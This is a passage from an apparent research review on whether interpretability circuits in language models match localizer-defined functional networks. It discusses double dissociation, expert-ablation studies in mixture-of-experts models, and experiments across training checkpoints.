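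Another extraction might find an equally faithful circuit with 150 of its 200 neurons in the network. To test how much this overlap can vary, researchers could search for a faithful circuit while penalizing every neuron outside the network and the core, then search again while penalizing the neurons inside the network. If both searches succeed, the model has enough components to handle agreement either inside or outside the network, and only ablation in the otherwise intact model can show which set it normally relies on.

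### Double dissociation

If ablating the network ruins agreement but leaves arithmetic intact, the two abilities may depend on separate systems, or agreement may be more fragile and fail first under any damage. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one place impairs the first ability and spares the second, and damage to another place does the opposite. If both abilities drew on one resource and agreement needed more of it, no damage to that resource would ruin arithmetic and spare agreement.

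The informal rubber-band test by Han and colleagues had this form, while Jamaa's social and mathematical localizers failed to produce a double dissociation.

Even a clear double dissociation does not prove that two systems are separate throughout. Suppose one attention head carries the subject's number to the verb, another carries a digit to the equals sign, and both send their output to the same MLP blocks. Removing either head harms only one task, yet the tasks share most of their components.

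A double dissociation can also arise where there is no boundary. If neurons range smoothly from those that matter only for language to those that matter only for arithmetic, ablating the 50 at each end will produce a perfect double dissociation. Han's domains may well form such a range, since they became much less distinct as the researchers kept more neurons. To tell whether a boundary exists, researchers would have to measure how much each neuron matters to each ability and check whether the neurons form two groups or one continuous spread.

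The result also depends on the statistical test. A full double dissociation requires each lesion to harm its own ability more than the other. A weaker test requires only that the two differences in harm add up to more than zero. All 17 of Wu's models passed the weaker test, but only five showed the full pattern. In Llama-3.1 70B, the difference was 8.8 for the Chinese neurons and −4.2 for the English ones. The total is positive, even though removing the English neurons seemed to harm Chinese more than English, but that effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

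Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) found in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* that the answer can also depend on the text and the measure. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers studied Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, plus one that is always on. They chose six families of 16 experts that the router favoured for particular kinds of text, and fixed their hypotheses before removing any experts. A family counted as a module if removing it harmed the model's performance on its own kind of text more than removing random experts did, and harmed performance on any other kind at most a third as much.

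| Family | Damage to its own kind of text | Level to beat, from random experts | Worst damage elsewhere | Module by raw effect? | Module allowing for uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Barely | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Yes | No |
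| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Barely not | No |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | No | No |

Damage here means the rise in the model's prediction loss. Only the Arabic family passed both versions of the rule, although Spanish had looked like a clear module on a different collection of texts. The mathematics experts looked selective when the researchers measured how well the model predicted solutions, but removing them lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics questions and 11 on general ones. These accuracy figures are rough because they come from only 25 and 80 questions.

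The Spanish and Arabic families share two experts, exactly the number expected by chance for families of this size, yet removing the Spanish family harmed performance on Arabic. Chance-level overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that two sets of units are independent. The most widely used experts were also largely replaceable, since removing up to 32 of them lowered accuracy on the general questions by only about 11 points. How often a model uses a unit is evidently a poor guide to how much its accuracy depends on that unit.

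However, each family seems to consist of the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next, so grouping experts by number would make it hard to find a module that uses different numbers at different depths. That may partly explain the low count of modules. The rule itself would suit a direct test of circuits and networks well, because it sets a standard for selectivity before anyone knows the result.

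### Models with built-in modules

If a test of an ordinary model finds no match between circuits and networks, the model may have no networks or the methods may have missed them. Testing a model with modules that researchers built in can help distinguish these explanations. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues made such models from Llama-3.2 1B and OLMo-2 1B in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025). They copied each layer four times to create experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, then added a router that sends each token to one expert per layer. Unlike the experts in Command A+, these are whole layers with their own attention heads.

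The researchers trained the four experts to do different jobs, using 3,055 examples in which GPT-4o had assigned each sentence of a worked answer to one of them. They then trained the router on the same examples, and finally the whole model on 939,000 examples without such labels. Removing the logic expert after training substantially lowered mathematics scores, while removing the social expert raised them slightly.

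The team then applied the three localizers from their earlier work. The top 1 percent of units selected by the language localizer were mostly in the language expert, and those selected by the multiple demand localizer were mostly in the logic expert. The theory of mind localizer did not identify the social expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that its ten pairs of stories were too few. If so, the same localizer's failures in ordinary models are weak evidence that those models lack a social network. But the social expert may not be a theory of mind module, since removing the world expert also considerably hurt performance on the social tasks in BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Repeating the test with the 100 new items per condition that Tsvilodub and colleagues wrote could help show which explanation is right. In the conference version of the paper, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and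 colleagues (2026) repeat the localizer analysis in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but they use the top 10 percent of units, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

The success with language may also have been easier to achieve than in an ordinary model. If the router sends sentences to the language expert and nonwords elsewhere, units in that expert will respond differently to the two just because of the routing. An ordinary model has no router to sort its input.

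The natural next step would be to look for circuits in these models, which nobody seems to have done. Because the borders are known, researchers could see how much overlap to expect when modules really exist. A recall of 0.30 in an ordinary model would look low if 95 percent of the agreement circuit lay inside the language expert here, but respectable if only 40 percent did. The paper also includes a version whose experts received sentences at random in the first stage of training, which could serve as the negative control that Salomone's study lacked. If a method reported four cognitive modules in that version, it would be finding modules that nobody had built in.

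In these models, a circuit can also cross module borders because its task needs more than one ability. In the Llama version, the first four layers send most tokens to the language expert whatever the task, and later layers send them to the expert for the subject. A circuit for a mathematical word problem would therefore have to pass through at least two modules. For such tasks, researchers should check whether each part of the circuit lies in the network for the ability it serves, and use the simple nesting test only for tasks that need one ability.

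Removing the language expert lowered scores on every benchmark, usually to the level of guessing. Mathematics problems reach the logic expert through the language expert, so these benchmarks show no double dissociation between language and mathematics, even though the model was designed with a separate language module. Failing to find a double dissociation in an ordinary model is therefore weak evidence against separate systems.

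Mixture-of-experts models differ from ordinary ones in more than their modules, so it would be useful to compare a matched pair. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) uses OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and OLMo, an ordinary model with the same tokenizer, depth and training data. The study removes experts from OLMoE and groups of hidden MLP neurons from OLMo, then scores how each removal affects performance on the grammatical phenomena in BLiMP. If circuits matched localizer networks in OLMoE but not in OLMo, the match would probably come from the architecture, and it would be weak evidence about ordinary models.

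### Circuits and networks during training

Researchers could also test the relationship by running the localizer and extracting the circuits at different points in training. The developers of some open models publish the checkpoints this requires, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. If the agreement circuit is built from the language network, the circuit's units should become selective for sentences by about the time the model learns agreement. If the circuit works well long before a stable network appears, it can't depend on that network, though the two might merge later.

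Timing alone is weak evidence, because almost everything improves early in training. Researchers would need tasks that models learn at different times and several training runs with different random seeds. If models always learn agreement when the network forms and learn hypernymy much later, researchers could check whether the hypernymy circuit grows inside the existing network or outside it. The earliest checkpoints won't be much use, because before a model can do a task, its scores on clean and corrupted prompts are nearly equal, so faithfulness is meaningless.

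AlKhamissi and colleagues followed their models with built-in experts through the last stage of training and report that the models used the experts consistently across checkpoints. This shows that specialization can persist through a long period of ordinary training. But the researchers had already built in the specialization, so the result doesn't show that networks form by themselves or that circuits form with them.

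Researchers could run a more decisive experiment by finding the units that become the language network in one training run, then restarting from an early checkpoint and holding those units at their average activations while the model learns. If circuits for agreement and plurals both develop again in a new set of units that a localizer also selects, the circuits and the network probably form together. If the model learns both tasks just as well and no new network appears, the circuits can form without one.
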